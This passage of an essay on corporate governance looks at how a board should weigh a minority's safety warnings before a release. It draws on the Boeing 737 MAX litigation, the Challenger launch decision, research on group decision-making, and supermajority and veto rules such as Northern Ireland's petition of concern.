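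At the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Settlement Hearing and Ruling of the Court* (2022), the stockholders' lawyer, Joel Friedlander, explained how his side had valued the case. He thought it would be very difficult to hold any director liable for what happened before the first crash. He saw a stronger claim in the months between the two crashes, when directors knew that a plane had gone down and could have pushed to ground the fleet.

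The settlement was for $237.5 million, which Friedlander described as by far the largest in a Delaware case of this kind. It was a little over 1 percent of the more than $20 billion that the grounding cost Boeing. The Columbian's *Boeing board agrees to $237.5 million settlement of 737 MAX shareholder lawsuit* reported that the directors' insurers paid it. A stockholder objected that no director had contributed anything, and his lawyer pointed out that the departing chief executive had left with $62 million. Fear of paying damages is therefore unlikely to change many directors' votes.

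Boeing also agreed that at least three directors would have expertise in aviation, engineering or product safety, and that a committee of independent directors would oversee aerospace safety and receive reports at least twice a year. A neutral ombudsperson would hear concerns from employees who do certification work on the regulator's behalf, and different people would serve as chair and chief executive. These reforms gave the board better information without giving a worried minority any power to ground a plane.

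Zurn asked at the hearing how many of the reforms were in the bylaws or other lasting documents. The separation of chair and chief executive was in such a document, but the rules on directors' expertise were in Boeing's governance principles, which the board could amend by itself, as far as the stockholders' lawyers knew. The settlement bound Boeing to those rules while it was in force, but a company that adopts similar rules voluntarily has no settlement to stop its board from changing them.

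### What a recorded warning changes

The reforms faced their first court test after a panel called a door plug blew off another 737 MAX at about 15,000 feet in January 2024. Workers had removed four bolts to make a repair and never put them back. Stockholders sued again, and Zurn (2026), in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, dismissed the case in August.

By this time, Boeing's directors discussed safety at every meeting, and the new safety committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years. The stockholders filled 95 pages with extracts from reports to the board and its committees, and argued that nearly every one was a red flag. Zurn held that the reports mostly showed directors doing what the law requires. Her reasons for rejecting individual warnings are a useful guide to what an alarmed director should write.

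Some of the warnings were too vague. The board knew that the Federal Aviation Administration had sent Boeing letters of investigation, but the complaint did not show that directors knew the letters were about missing records of removed parts. Other warnings, about debris left inside planes, poor control of tools and unapproved parts, described real problems, but nobody claimed that these had caused the door plug to come off.

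The hardest case concerned workers who wrongly certified that they had completed a manufacturing step. In 2023, the audit committee received a report that the problem had held steady since 2021 and that efforts to fix it had "not yet show[n] meaningful improvement". Zurn still found no red flag, because management had investigated the causes, added training and was still trying. On this reading, a majority can satisfy the law with a response that has not worked, as long as it is sincere.

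Suppose one of the two alarmed directors writes to the board that the shutoff valve failed in three of forty tests, that the company's licence requires it to work, and that a failure in a customer's home would fill the house with gas. If the valve later kills someone, the other five directors can't claim that they didn't know. A vague warning such as "I am not comfortable with the safety of this product" would be of very little use in a later lawsuit.

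The five would still have a good defence if they had taken the letter seriously. Section 141(e) protects directors who rely in good faith on officers, employees and carefully chosen experts. Relying on management's briefing looks much less like good faith after a colleague has explained what it left out, so a prudent majority would ask for a new assessment, preferably from someone who didn't write the briefing. If they are then wrongly told that the valve is safe, they will probably not be liable. They would be at serious risk of liability if they refused to discuss the letter, or if they agreed that the valve was unsafe and illegal to sell but released the product anyway.

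The law therefore gives the majority reason to respond to an alarm, but very little reason to agree with it. This is partly sensible, because most minority alarms about rare catastrophes are false, and judges who already know the outcome are badly placed to decide which alarms deserved belief. But the law does little for an alarmed minority that turns out to be right.

A majority that decides to wait faces little legal risk under these cases. The stockholders had accused Boeing of setting reckless production targets, and Zurn treated the company's repeated postponements of those targets as evidence of good faith. Directors who say the law requires them to launch on time are nearly always mistaken.

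The warning also needs to be in the company's formal records. Stockholders usually inspect company records before they file a suit of this kind, and since March 2025 Delaware has mostly limited them to formal ones such as minutes and board materials, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands*. These do not include informal emails, which stockholders had often demanded before, so a warning that a director sends only by email may never reach anyone outside the company. Good records also help the majority. The law firm Weil Gotshal (2021) read the first Boeing ruling as a reminder to boards to document their safety oversight.

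### Dangers that no law covers

Delaware courts are stricter about legal risk than about business risk. A director may not knowingly let the company break the law, but deciding how much business risk to accept is part of the job. In a 2022 case about the hacking of the software company SolarWinds, the Court of Chancery noted that no Delaware court had held directors liable solely for failing to monitor a business risk, although it could imagine an extreme case in which they would be liable. Zurn relied on the same distinction when she classed Boeing's inexperienced workforce and late repairs as business risks.

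This makes the duty weakest for new kinds of product. Regulators have written detailed rules for aircraft and ice cream, but a new technology could kill many people without its maker breaking any rule. AI is only partly in this position, because a California law passed in 2025 requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A director who warns that a release would violate the framework is therefore warning of a breach of law, which the other directors cannot treat as a difference of opinion. A director who has found a danger that the framework doesn't mention is in a weaker legal position, even if that danger is worse.

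### How dissent protects the dissenter

Courts judge each director's conduct separately, so an alarmed director has a personal reason to get a no vote into the minutes. The Model Business Corporation Act, on which most American states base their company law, makes this close to essential. Under section 8.24(d), the law presumes that a director who attends a meeting has agreed to whatever the board does there. To avoid this, the director must do one of three things:

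- object at the start to holding the meeting or doing business at it;
- have a dissent or abstention entered in the minutes;
- give written notice of it to the person presiding before the meeting ends, or to the company immediately afterwards.

A director who votes yes and regrets it the next morning can't use any of these.

Delaware has no general rule like this. The nearest equivalent is section 174, which makes directors personally liable for unlawful dividends and share buybacks. A director can avoid that liability by having a dissent entered in the minutes at the time, or, if absent, immediately after learning of the decision. For a product release, a Delaware company's minutes serve only as evidence, but they are likely to be the best evidence a dissenting director has.

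An alarmed director can also resign. Item 5.02 of the SEC's Form 8-K requires a listed American company to disclose within four business days that a director has resigned or declined to stand again because of a disagreement over its operations, policies or practices, if an executive officer knows of the disagreement. The company must describe the disagreement, file any letter the director has written about it and give the director a chance to correct its account. This is one of the few ways a single director can alert the public without breaching confidentiality, but it doesn't work if the director cites personal reasons for leaving.

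Resigning also loses the minority a vote. The remaining directors can usually fill the empty seat themselves, so a board that was split five to two may soon be split six to one. Threatening to resign may therefore be more effective than resigning. Section 141(b) allows a resignation to take effect on a future event, so a director could submit one that takes effect only if the company releases the product. The other directors would then know before they voted that going ahead would likely lead to a public explanation.

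### Public benefit corporations

The duty of oversight protects the company. In the 2021 Boeing ruling, Zurn acknowledged that the people who died were the primary victims, but the lawsuit was about the billions of dollars the company and its investors had lost. If a product would do $100 billion of harm to strangers and cost its maker only $5 billion, an ordinary board that thinks only of its stockholders will take too much risk.

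The public benefit corporation, a form that both Anthropic and OpenAI now use, offers a partial remedy. It is a for-profit company whose charter also names a public benefit to pursue. Its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the named benefit. They are therefore supposed to count harm to the public, which can lower the number of alarms needed to justify a delay, as in the earlier calculation.

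However, almost nobody can force directors to do this balancing. The people who might be harmed can't sue over it. Stockholders can, but only if together they own at least 2 percent of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. Even then, directors who are informed and have no conflict of interest lose only if no person of ordinary, sound judgment would have approved their decision. The form also doesn't change the voting rules, so two alarmed directors out of seven are still outvoted. It mainly helps a majority that already wants to wait, because it removes any doubt about whether the board may give up profit to protect strangers.

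### Directors in the United Kingdom

A lone director has slightly more power under British law than in Delaware, where the bylaws determine who may call a board meeting. Under Britain's model articles, the default rules for companies that don't write their own, any director may call one. The majority still decides, and the chair can break a tie.

Shareholders can remove a director of a British company by a simple majority vote, as they can in most Delaware companies. But under the Companies Act 2006 the director may speak at the meeting where they vote, and can normally require the company to send shareholders the director's written statement beforehand. An alarmed director whom a large investor wants to dismiss can therefore make their case to shareholders before the vote.

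The Act also requires directors to exercise reasonable care, skill and diligence, and a company's articles can't exempt them from liability for negligence. On paper, a British board that carelessly dismissed a specific warning would be more exposed to liability than a Delaware board that did the same. In practice, the difference is probably smaller, because shareholders need a court's permission to continue a suit on the company's behalf, and such suits are rare.

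## Judging whether an alarm is credible

Suppose the two alarmed directors have written down exactly what worries them. Most of the other five can't check the engineering themselves, but they can ask six questions: whether the two have explained how the harm would happen, whether anyone else can inspect their evidence, whether they know the field, whether they reached their views separately, how their past alarms turned out, and what finding would change their minds. Each question helps to identify a serious alarm, but it can also lead a board to dismiss a true one. The launch of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 illustrates both effects unusually well because investigators later questioned nearly everyone who took part in the decision.

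### The night before the Challenger launch

Pairs of rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the shuttle's two booster rockets. At ignition the joints flexed, and the rings had a fraction of a second to move into place and hold back the hot gas. Since 1982 NASA had classified the seal as a part with no backup, whose failure could destroy the shuttle.

On 27 January, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, learned that the temperature at launch the next morning would be about 26°F. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F, in January 1985. After that flight, the engineer Roger Boisjoly had found jet-black grease between the two rings, which meant that gas had got past the first one. He thought that cold made the rubber too stiff to seal in time, and if the first ring sealed late, the second might not seal at all.

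Boisjoly could not say how likely this was. He and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, had been trying since October to get data on how well the O-rings sprang back into shape. Some evidence also counted against his concern. Gas had leaked past an O-ring on a flight at 75°F, though less of it. An O-ring had also sealed at 30°F in two tests, but neither test used a real booster joint.

The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the space shuttle Challenger accident, reconstructed the debate from testimony. On a conference call that began at 8:45 the evening before the launch, Robert Lund, vice president of engineering at the contractor Thiokol, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters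 for NASA, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without one. He said that under such a rule NASA might have to wait until April.

Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer privately but took thirty. Boisjoly and Thompson argued their case again, with photographs and a sketch, and stopped when they saw they were not persuading the managers. Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol executive present, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, made the decision without the engineers. At about 11 p.m. Thiokol told NASA the data were inconclusive and that it now recommended launching. The next morning Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board.

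About ten engineers were in the room at Thiokol, and only two kept objecting, but Boisjoly testified that no engineer spoke in favour of launching, before or after the private discussion. A chair could have taken the other eight engineers' silence as reassurance. When Thiokol came back on the line, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody answered. Boisjoly said that nobody had polled him. The earlier calculation treats a silent director as having looked and found nothing wrong, so a board using it should ask each member by name.

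### Who has to prove what

Contractors normally had to convince NASA that their equipment was ready to launch, but on the night before Challenger's launch the engineers had to show that it would fail. Lund told the Commission that "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and that he had not noticed the change until days later. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that he could never have proved that all the seals on the boosters would fail, because five of them did not.

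The change in what Thiokol had to prove probably mattered more than any fact about the seals. Both sides agreed by 11 p.m. that the data were inconclusive. Inconclusive data allowed a launch because Thiokol had to show that the seals would fail, but would have kept the shuttle on the ground if it had needed to show that they would work.

A board's rule therefore has to specify what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. If objectors must prove danger, the board will tend to miss hazards in new products, for which there is little evidence either way. The required level of proof matters too. In the earlier example, a delay was worthwhile once the chance of disaster passed one in 4,000. Requiring the two directors to show that disaster is more likely than not would set the threshold 2,000 times too high.

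A board should split the burden of proof between the objectors and the members who want to release a product. If the majority had to prove that a product is safe beyond any doubt, nothing would ever be released, and any objector could block every release. The objectors should have to describe a specific danger and give some reason to believe in it, without having to prove it. The majority should then have to answer only that danger, to a standard the board chose before the dispute began, such as passing a named test. If they can't answer it yet, the board waits for a limited time.

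The rule should also separate a decision about one release from a change in general policy. In the first call that afternoon, Thiokol thought the launch should wait until noon or later the next day. By evening it was recommending a minimum temperature, and Mulloy was arguing about how that would affect launches until April. NASA could have postponed one launch without accepting 53°F as a permanent limit.

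### Whether better charts would have stopped the launch

The statistician Edward Tufte later argued in *Visual Explanations* that the engineers had failed to make their case. He thought they had not presented the data in a form that people could easily digest, according to Vice's *Could Better Data Design Have Prevented Challenger*. Their charts described damage on particular flights, but none plotted damage against temperature for every flight. Tufte drew one that did, and the few cold launches stood out clearly. The software designer Bruce Tognazzini went further in AskTog's *From Tog on Software Design*, writing that the engineers would have saved the crew if they had sent this chart to their managers.

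The pattern was real, since only four of the 21 launches at 61°F or warmer had shown signs of heat damage to the O-rings, while every colder launch had. In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley used the records of earlier flights to estimate that the chance of a catastrophic O-ring failure at 31°F was at least 13 percent. This estimate is very uncertain because it extrapolates far below any temperature at which the shuttle had flown. But even a risk a hundred times smaller would have been well above the level that justified a delay in the earlier example.

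Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (1996) replied in *Representation and Misrepresentation* that Tufte had misunderstood the engineers' argument. His chart used temperatures the engineers did not have that night, and it mixed air temperatures with O-ring temperatures, which can differ a good deal. It also combined different kinds of damage into one score, when the engineers were worried specifically about gas leaking past the first ring.

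Tufte seems right that a chart of every flight would have been more persuasive, but his critics also seem right that the engineers were in no position to draw it. They had about six hours between hearing the forecast and starting the main call, and Lund testified that they were still making charts as they sent them. NASA had far more people and records, and drawing the chart would have been its job if it had needed to show that the seals would work in the cold. A board that receives a badly presented alarm can give the objectors an analyst and access to the data before it judges their case.

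### The six checks

An objector who can explain step by step how the harm would happen gives others a mechanism to test. Each step in Boisjoly's account, from cold rubber to escaping gas, could be tested by experiment. But people sometimes notice a danger long before anyone can explain it. In November 1961 the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz linked the sedative thalidomide to severe birth defects, and its maker withdrew it in West Germany within two weeks. Scientists did not identify the main protein involved until 2010. A board should therefore accept a worrying pattern in place of a mechanism.

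Photographs, test results and calculations give the majority evidence they can inspect, so they don't have to rely on the objector's confidence. But the company may control that evidence. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who opposed the Challenger launch, had asked for data for months, and on the call the night before the launch, people held the lack of data against him. If an objector has requested a reasonable test and management has not run it, the board should treat the missing data as a reason to run the test.

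**Relevant expertise.** Boisjoly and Thompson worked on the parts in question, but some of the managers who overruled them did not. Expertise is a good reason to give an alarm more weight, but it is a poor requirement for being heard, because outsiders sometimes ask questions that specialists have stopped asking. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, had been on the programme for less than three years. He asked how NASA could accept a launch below 40°F, which he understood to be the lowest temperature the motor was qualified for. NASA's managers told him the decision was not his concern.

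**Independence from other objectors.** Alarms that rest on one shared source count for less than independent ones, as with the memo in the earlier example. The Thiokol engineers had worked together from the same flights and tests, so their objections did not amount to ten separate alarms. But they may have agreed because the evidence was good. A board should consider independence when counting alarms, but it should still answer a single alarm. It should also check whether the majority's opinions are independent. During the break, Hardy consulted several advisers who were all looking at the same charts, and none of them disagreed with him.

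**The objector's past record.** As the earlier calculation showed, an objection is weaker evidence when it comes from someone who objects to everything. But a safe outcome is also weak evidence against a warning about a small chance of disaster. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned in a memo, which the Online Ethics Center reproduces, that without urgent work on the joint "we stand in jeopardy of losing a flight". Several shuttles then flew and returned safely. Someone keeping a simple tally would have counted each of those flights as a false alarm, even though Boisjoly had given one warning about a fault that nobody had fixed.

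Asking objectors what would change their minds is the best protection against an objection that blocks a release indefinitely, because an objector who can name a test has also described how the release could go ahead. Thiokol's engineers did this when they said they would accept a Challenger launch at 53°F. A precise answer can be open to attack, however. The engineers chose 53°F only because it was the lowest temperature they had experience of, and NASA called it arbitrary. Even Thiokol's Allan McDonald, who opposed the launch, could see why. But a launch at 26°F would have been far outside that experience wherever anyone drew the line. Some honest objectors won't know which test would satisfy them, and the board should help them work it out. It can also fairly ask the majority what result would make them stop.

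A board should require only three of the six checks: a specific danger, some reason to believe in it, and a serious attempt to say what would resolve it. The other three are better used to decide how much time and money to spend on an answer. Very few true alarms would pass all six, because the two directors would need expertise, a good record, separate sources, and data from a company that might not want to provide it.

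### Facts that only one director knows

An alarm can pass every check and still fail because the group barely discusses the evidence for it. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, tested this with groups of four students who had to choose the best of three candidates for student president. Candidate A was the best, with eight good points and four bad ones. In some groups, everyone read everything. In the others, each member read all four of A's bad points but only two good ones, which no one else in the group had. These groups could have assembled all the information by talking.

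When everyone had all the information, 83 percent of 18 groups chose A, the right answer. When A's good points were scattered among the members, only 18 percent of 38 groups did. Discussion mostly reminded people of what they already liked about the candidate who went on to win. The seven groups that chose A despite the scattered information had all, by chance, started with at least two members who favoured A. The number is small, but it suggests that a second supporter helps a great deal.

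Later experiments have repeated the main result many times. Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 such studies in 2012 and found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the evidence for it was scattered among their members, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. A company can't easily avoid this problem by having a panel of AI models review a release. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) adapted the test for groups of AI models, and *Consilience* (2026) describes such groups as making many of the same mistakes as human groups.

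Board members do no better than students. In *Quality of group decisions by board members* (Coffeng, Van Steenbergen and colleagues, 2021), 141 board members of Dutch non-profit organisations tried to choose a manager in groups of three. Only eight of the 42 groups that reached a decision chose the best candidate. In 35 groups, a majority favoured the same candidate before the discussion, and 29 of those groups chose that candidate. The board members were still fairly confident that they had chosen well.

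Coffeng and colleagues also had half the groups follow a discussion procedure, either filling in a table of pros and cons or assigning each member a candidate to argue for. Three of 21 groups with a procedure chose correctly, compared with five of 21 without one. The procedures didn't help, although they made members feel they had weighed the pros and cons better. The task was short, and participants had to work from memory, which is harder than deciding with documents at hand, as a board can. Still, a board should not assume that filling in a form about an alarm means it has dealt with the alarm.

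*Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) reports an experiment in which disagreement helped groups more than procedure did. The researchers asked students which of four candidates they preferred for a pilot's job, then used the answers to form groups of three. The table shows how often each kind of group found the best candidate when the information was split among its members.

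| Views before the discussion | Groups that chose correctly |
|---|---|
| All three preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagreed, and all were wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagreed, and one was right | 26 of 42 (62%) |

Groups with a disagreement talked for about 26 minutes on average, versus 15 for groups without one, and brought up more of the available facts. Even a dissenter who was wrong improved the group's chances. This is a reason to hear out an alarm that is probably false, though the benefit comes from the discussion and doesn't require a long delay.

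These experiments show that a group can easily talk for half an hour without using important information that one member has. They can't show how often minorities are right, because the researchers designed each task so that the majority would start out wrong, whereas most alarms about rare catastrophes are false.

### Sincere objectors and appointed ones

Some boards appoint a member as devil's advocate to argue against the proposal. This is appealing because nobody has to be truly worried, and colleagues don't take the criticism personally. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether a devil's advocate works as well as real disagreement, and describes two experiments in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018).

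In the first experiment, people discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should receive. The researchers scripted the other members' messages. Some participants faced a member who sincerely wanted a much higher award, and others faced a devil's advocate, whom the experimenter had asked to argue for it. Both dissenters used identical words. Participants who faced the sincere dissenter then considered both sides, while those who faced the devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons for their original view.

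In the second experiment, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*) compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. One kind believed the position they argued, and the group knew it. Even so, only the sincere dissenter led people to produce more and better solutions to a management problem. Being asked to play the role was apparently enough to remove the benefit. A chair who invites a worried director to "play devil's advocate for us" may therefore unintentionally weaken a real alarm.

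However, Nemeth measured people's thoughts and ideas, not whether groups made the right decision. Studies that tested decisions have more mixed results. *Uncovering hidden profiles* found that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but also had more personal conflict. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite two earlier reviews that favour the technique, while Coffeng and colleagues cite a more recent one that found no robust benefit when information was scattered. An appointed critic is probably worth having on a board where everyone agrees, but a board that already has two sincere objectors should use the time to hear them instead.

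### A fast review from outside

If the board still can't tell whether an alarm is sound, it can ask someone who has no stake in the launch. The question should be narrow enough to answer quickly. A reviewer might need a year to determine whether a product is safe, but only a week to determine whether a seal still works at 26°F.

The Challenger investigation shows the difference between proving the cause of a disaster and testing a specific warning. President Reagan gave the Commission 120 days to establish the probable cause of the accident and recommend corrective action. On 11 February, eight days after the order, Feynman squeezed a piece of O-ring material in a clamp, put it in a glass of ice water at a public hearing, and showed that it did not spring back when he released it. This did not prove what had destroyed the shuttle, but it directly addressed the effect of cold on the O-rings,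 which Boisjoly had been unable to quantify.

British construction law has an established procedure for getting quick outside decisions. A 1996 Act lets either party to a construction contract take a dispute to an independent adjudicator at any time. The adjudicator is meant to be appointed and given the case within seven days, and the decision is normally due 28 days after that. The parties must comply with it, but they can reopen the dispute later in court or arbitration. Many of these disputes involve technical questions, such as whether a builder's work is defective. A similar timetable would fit roughly within the one-month delay in the earlier example.

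A fast review can favor the side that had more time to prepare. In construction disputes, one side can spend months preparing a claim and leave the other with days to answer it. On a board, management is more likely to have that advantage because it has the staff and the data. The alarmed directors should therefore help choose the reviewer and write the question. The reviewer should also have direct access to the test results and the people who ran the tests, since a reviewer who sees only management's briefing will probably repeat its mistakes.

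The board should also decide beforehand what it will do if the reviewer can't reach a conclusion in time. Otherwise, the members who want to release can treat "we found no proof of danger" as approval, which is much the same mistake Thiokol's managers made.

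## Requiring a supermajority or granting a veto

A board can make every release harder to approve instead of judging whether an alarm is credible. If a release needs five votes out of seven, any three directors can stop it without convincing anyone else. A veto gives the same power to a named person or group.

### Which decision needs the extra votes

A supermajority requirement favors the side that wants the motion to fail. It helps an alarmed minority if the board needs five votes to release a product, but it helps the members who want to release it if a launch date is already set and the board needs five votes to stop the launch.

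| Directors who favour release | Five votes needed to release | Simple majority | Five votes needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 7 | Released | Released | Released |
| 4 | Held back | Released | Released |
| 3 | Held back | Held back | Released |
| 0 to 2 | Held back | Held back | Held back |

At the second company, the product would go on sale even if four directors considered it dangerous. A board can make this mistake by accident if its bylaws require five votes for "any decision about product safety", because three directors can then keep a product on the market after the other four have voted to withdraw it. The supermajority requirement should apply only to releasing a product or expanding its use, and a simple majority should be enough to stop or recall it.

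Delaware lets a company write such a requirement into its charter or bylaws, but the wording also has to specify whether the required share is of all board seats or only of the directors present. If a release needs five votes on a seven-seat board, the two alarmed directors can't block it when the other five all vote yes. If one of those five is absent or abstains, or the seat is empty, the release gets only four votes and fails. With two empty seats, any one director can block a release, and with three, even a unanimous board can't approve one.

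Requiring two thirds of the votes cast has the opposite weakness. A vote of four to two with one abstention would pass. But if only four directors attended, three of them could approve a release, even though three is less than a majority of the full board.

Counting objections avoids both problems. A board could let an ordinary majority approve a release unless three directors vote against it. Blocking a release then takes three votes however many seats are empty, and directors cannot block one by staying away, as long as the others make a quorum.

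### What each extra vote costs

In "A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions", a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*, the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argue that the best voting rule is the one that minimizes the sum of two costs. External costs are the harm a person expects from decisions the group makes against their wishes. These fall as more people have to agree, and reach zero under unanimity, because nobody willingly consents to being harmed. Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, including the value of deals the group never manages to make. These rise with each extra person who has to agree, and very steeply near unanimity.

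Bargaining makes decision costs rise steeply as a rule approaches unanimity. Under majority rule, if one member demands too much for a vote, the others can turn to someone else. Under unanimity they can't, so the most stubborn member gets the best terms. Econlib's *The Costs of Decision-Making*, a later chapter of the book, gives the example of towns where 20 percent of nearby property owners can block an exception to the zoning rules. Getting consent from 80 percent of owners is much easier than getting it from all of them, because no single owner can block the exception.

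The figures from the earlier calculation give a rough idea of both costs for the board of seven. The table assumes that a blocked product never goes on sale and that directors vote on their own evidence. The losses are averages per release.

| Votes needed to release | Directors who can block | Loss from dangerous products released | Loss from safe products blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | $13 million | $33 million |
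| 5 | 3 | $3 million | $148 million |
| 6 | 2 | $0.4 million | $423 million |
| 7 | 1 | $0.02 million | $790 million |

Raising the requirement from four votes to five prevents about $10 million of expected harm but loses about $115 million worth of good products. The benefit would match the loss only if a catastrophe did about $1.2 trillion of damage instead of $100 billion. That is far more damage than a faulty consumer product could do, but less than the Covid pandemic did. Letting three directors permanently block a product could therefore make sense at a company whose product might help someone start a pandemic, but it would be a poor rule almost anywhere else.

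Buchanan and Tullock count only the costs to members of the group. The people a product might kill usually have no seat on the board, so even a unanimity rule doesn't protect them.

### When a hard block is worth having

The best-known argument for a veto is that a catastrophe is irreversible. Buchanan and Tullock make a similar point about property rights. They argue that a person may sensibly refuse any rule much weaker than unanimity when a collective decision could do them severe damage.

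A better reason to require a supermajority or grant a veto is that the majority has money at stake. Suppose four of the seven members own shares that will double in value on launch day, and would vote yes whatever they found. Their votes then provide no evidence about the product. If the other three all object, the chance of danger is about 4 percent, so cancelling the product is far better than releasing it, and delaying it is slightly better than cancelling.

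Being able to block a decision also gives a minority bargaining power. Two directors who can refuse their consent may get another month of testing, a smaller first release and a promise to monitor customers without having to block anything, while two who can only ask for the testing may get nothing.

The same bargaining power is also the main argument against a veto, because its holder can ask for anything. A dispute can then spread to unrelated business, leave the organisation unable to act, and give everyone else a reason to get rid of the holder or the veto. All of this happened in Cyprus, where the 1960 constitution required separate majorities of Greek and Turkish Cypriot representatives for tax laws (Schwartz, 2014, *Petitions of Concern*). In 1961 the Turkish Cypriot members blocked new tax laws because they thought the government was too slow to fill their quota of public service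 jobs. The Greek Cypriot president, Makarios, kept applying the old laws anyway. In 1963 he proposed abolishing several of the vetoes, and power-sharing collapsed in violence soon afterwards.

Shareholders can usually dismiss directors, so a company can quietly remove a director whose veto is troublesome. A veto is therefore secure only if its holder's job is secure. But if nobody can dismiss the holder, the holder's mistakes are very hard to correct.

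Buchanan and Tullock suggest reducing this kind of bargaining by replacing one large decision with a series of small ones. If a board votes first on releasing a product to a thousand customers and later on releasing it to ten thousand, each consent is worth less, so members gain less by withholding it. The board also learns from the first release before voting on the second.

### Northern Ireland's petition of concern

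The Northern Ireland Assembly has a detailed record of how people use a protective veto. Most of its members register as unionists, who want to stay in the United Kingdom, or nationalists, who want a united Ireland. After the 1998 peace agreement, any 30 of the 108 members could present a petition of concern about any vote. The proposal then needed support from either a majority overall and a majority of each group, or 60 percent overall and 40 percent of each group. This was meant to stop one community from using its numbers against the other.

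Members of the Northern Ireland Assembly used the petition of concern seven times between December 1999 and October 2002, according to Schwartz. The Detail's *Stormont's petition of concern used 115 times in five years* matched signatures to parties and found 115 uses, on 31 bills and motions, between 2011 and 2016. The Democratic Unionist Party (DUP), whose 38 seats were enough to file a petition without allies, signed 86 of them, 82 alone. The two main nationalist parties, Sinn Féin and the SDLP, signed 29 each.

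The veto was meant to protect vulnerable communities, but many of these petitions had little to do with that. In 2015 members presented 60, mostly about welfare reform. That November the Assembly voted 53 to 52 for a motion supporting same-sex marriage, but a DUP petition blocked it. Same-sex couples could not marry in Northern Ireland until 2020, after the UK Parliament had changed the law while the Assembly was suspended. Petitions could also block penalties for misconduct, which need a vote to pass. Of the five members found guilty of misconduct since September 2012, three escaped any penalty this way.

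The raw total overstates the damage, because members often presented a separate petition for each amendment to a bill. The political scientist Jonathan Tonge told MPs that about 70 bills passed in those five years and that petitions affected only a small share, according to Hansard's *Northern Ireland (Ministers, Elections and Petitions of Concern) Bill (First sitting) Debate* (2021). Schwartz found that the Assembly had enacted 86 laws since 2007, only 15 fewer than the Scottish Parliament, which has wider powers and no such veto. Members therefore used petitions to block action on particular subjects repeatedly, while most other business went ahead.

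These counts leave out proposals that nobody made. Daniel Holder, of the Committee on the Administration of Justice, a Belfast human rights group, told the same MPs that ministers dropped plans they expected someone to veto. Nobody knows how many plans they dropped. A company would have the same difficulty counting missing proposals, because engineers may stop proposing products they expect one director to block.

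Petitions of concern had almost disappeared before the mechanism was reformed. The Northern Ireland Assembly shrank from 108 members to 90 at the 2017 election, which left no party with the 30 seats needed to file a petition alone. *The First Report on the Use of the Petition of Concern Mechanism* (Northern Ireland Office, 2020) recorded none in the first half of 2020, and *The Fourth Report on the Use of the Petition of Concern Mechanism* (UK Parliament, 2022) recorded none in the second half of 2021. An Assembly committee had earlier agreed that the number of signatures required should fall in proportion if the Assembly shrank. That would have lowered it to 25, and the DUP, with 28 seats, could have kept filing petitions alone. The number of signatures required relative to the size of the largest party probably mattered more than any appeal to restraint.

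The *Northern Ireland (Ministers, Elections and Petitions of Concern) Act 2022* then changed the procedure:

- Thirty members must sign, from more than one party (independents can count as the second party).
- After a 14-day consideration period, 30 members must confirm the petition, or it lapses.
- Nobody can use a petition to block a penalty for misconduct or the early vote on a bill's general principles.
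- The Speaker and deputy speakers can't sign.

The parties had also agreed that petitions would not apply to motions without legal effect, but the Act left the Assembly to write that exclusion into its own rules, and it had not done so by January 2026. That month, unionist parties used a petition to defeat a non-binding motion on observer status in the European Parliament, the first successful petition since 2015, according to agendaNi's *Unionists veto EU observer status motion*.

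In November the DUP presented another petition, against a bill that would have required a staffing plan for schools that teach in Irish. Slugger O'Toole's *Weekly Bulletin 14/11/26* (2026) reported that the DUP's leader linked the petition to Sinn Féin's "arrogance" in a dispute over a parade, although another DUP member denied that the party was punishing anyone. The Ulster Unionist Party (UUP), which also signed, objected that the bill was costly and duplicated existing work. Tuairisc.ie's *Bille Gaelscolaíochta Shinn Féin caite i dtraipisí i ndiaidh vóta i Stormont* reported that the bill fell on 24 November even though 43 of the 73 members present backed it.

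The requirement for more than one party had little effect here, because the DUP and the UUP are both unionist. The waiting period gave the parties two weeks to negotiate, but neither side changed its position. Slugger O'Toole's *Has Northern Ireland’s community veto problem been solved?* (2026) reports that Schwartz and Stephen Farry, a former Assembly member, concluded at a seminar in December that the problem had eased but not gone away.

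Restricting one veto can also lead people to use another. In Northern Ireland's cabinet, the Executive, three ministers can demand a cross-community vote. CAJ's *Briefing note on the NI Ministers Elections and PoC Bill* (2021) noted that ministers had already used this veto as often in the term then under way as in all of 2011 to 2016, and suggested that it might be replacing the petition of concern. A board that limits its formal veto should check whether objectors can still block a release by missing meetings or withholding a budget.

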